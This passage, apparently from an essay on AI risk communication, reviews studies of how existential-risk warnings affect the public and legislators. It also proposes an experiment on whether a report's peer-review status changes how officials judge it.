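Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a government has to choose among them. If an agency with ten AI analysts moves four of them to biological weapons after a frightening report, only six are left for discrimination and fraud, even if all ten are as concerned about those problems as before. In the first two experiments, participants also ranked outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of the distraction charge uses the ratings. Participants read five headlines once, so the results may not hold for months of coverage.

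*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the finding weighs against a simple version of the charge, that frightened individuals stop caring about present harms, but argues that the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention is still an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* goes further, arguing that even the usual list of immediate harms does not adequately describe what AI may do to poorer countries.

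Critics who make the argument about institutions need evidence such as how many grants, staff and hearings went to each kind of risk before and after a prominent warning. The Paris summit statement, which left out loss of control, is one case against them. But one summit can't settle the question, and a ministry's budget might show different priorities from its communiqué.

### Which warnings move the public

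People can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on AI risk communication for public mobilization, tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children were the strongest. The paper argues that campaigners need the public to demand action on AI, so the test was a search for effective messages rather than a neutral study of opinion. The result is still a little surprising, given how readily newspapers put extinction in their headlines.

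A longer, more detailed case may better persuade people who are already interested. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at Harvard before and after an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Afterwards, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. About 96% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

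These figures come from people who chose to spend an evening on that subject. Without a comparison group, a before-and-after survey also can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of sitting among people who accept it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same statement about a global priority in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The audience probably accounts for much of the gap, though AI had also advanced a great deal by March 2026.

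### What gets a legislator's attention

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best experiment on AI and policymakers, which took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails offered expert information with a fact sheet, some told a story, and a control version described only the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they presented AI as a matter of economic and technological competition or of ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

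Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. Legislators responded equally to the ethical and economic versions. If this still holds, a vivid scenario without peer review, such as *AI 2027*, could attract as much attention from legislators as a technical assessment.

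However, a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, and a junior aide may have done the clicking. Schiff and Schiff (2024) also report in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that well-resourced legislatures engaged much more, so the legislators with the least access to expertise were also the hardest to reach.

A Danish experiment suggests that politicians look for data. Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 political candidates, offering each a report on public concerns, rival parties' activities, news coverage or official statistics. According to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, the reports on statistics and public concerns drew the most interest. Senninger and Seeberg did not test whether candidates' interest depended on the statistics having been reviewed.

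For *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer randomly assigned members of a state legislature in the American South to receive research on pending bills, and measured the legislators' positions. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, an interview with Zelizer and another researcher, presents the work as grounds for optimism about lawmakers. The other researcher found that when a legislator joins a new committee mid-term, the legislator's usual cosponsors start voting the same way more often on the committee's subjects.

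That finding makes the number of people who read a report less important. If a draft persuades two members of a technology committee, a dozen colleagues who never open it may also accept its conclusion. They would hear of it from someone they trust, probably without learning whether the draft had passed peer review.

### Whom legislators say they trust

For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and asked them to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each group on AI. On AI policy in general, Democrats on average ranked academic researchers and think tanks second, and Republicans ranked them third. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked them second. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

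The survey treated "academic researchers and think tanks" as one group, so it can't show whether legislators care about peer review. A professor with a journal article counted the same as RAND with an interim report. Only about 2% of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues. Even so, a year before ChatGPT, 65% of respondents already favored the early-action side of the evidence dilemma, saying it was better to start regulating AI then than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

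Jacobson and colleagues also compared two Colorado bills. In 2021 no academics testified on a bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. The next year six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and more Republicans voted for it. The academics may have helped, but the bills covered different subjects and faced different opponents. Many insurance industry representatives had come to oppose the first.

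Party loyalty may have mattered less for AI than for older disputes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising. Jacobson and colleagues think the chance for cooperation in US legislatures has been shrinking since 2022, as lobbying has become better organised and proposals more demanding. If they are right, officials may increasingly judge an unreviewed report by which side it helps.

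### An experiment on review status

No published experiment seems to have given officials the same AI risk report and changed only its stated review status. Researchers could do this without deceiving anyone by using the AI Impacts survey, because its main figures stayed the same between the preprint and the journal article. All the officials would receive the same two-page summary of the survey. One group would also read that it was first released as a preprint, a second would read this along with a short explanation of peer review, a third would read that a journal had published it, and a fourth would read nothing about its review status.

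The researchers could separately vary whether the summary named a well-known institution, to compare the effect of reputation with that of review. They should also ask officials to do more than rate credibility, such as writing a short note for a minister, which would show whether they pass on the review status, and choosing between a reporting rule and a licensing law. A few weeks later, the researchers could send half the officials an update with newer survey results and check which figures the officials used in a second note.

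The main obstacle is recruiting enough officials. If the label shifts their ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, about as much as the short explanation did in Wingen and colleagues' last experiment, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Jacobson and colleagues invited every state legislator in the United States and got 129 responses, enough for two groups of about 64. With groups that small, researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation.

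Researchers could copy Schiff and Schiff's method by stating the review status in an email and counting clicks. This would reach far more offices but measure only attention. To measure judgement, they would probably have to recruit civil servants and legislative staff in several countries through their employers, and the officials with the least time to read would be the hardest to enrol.
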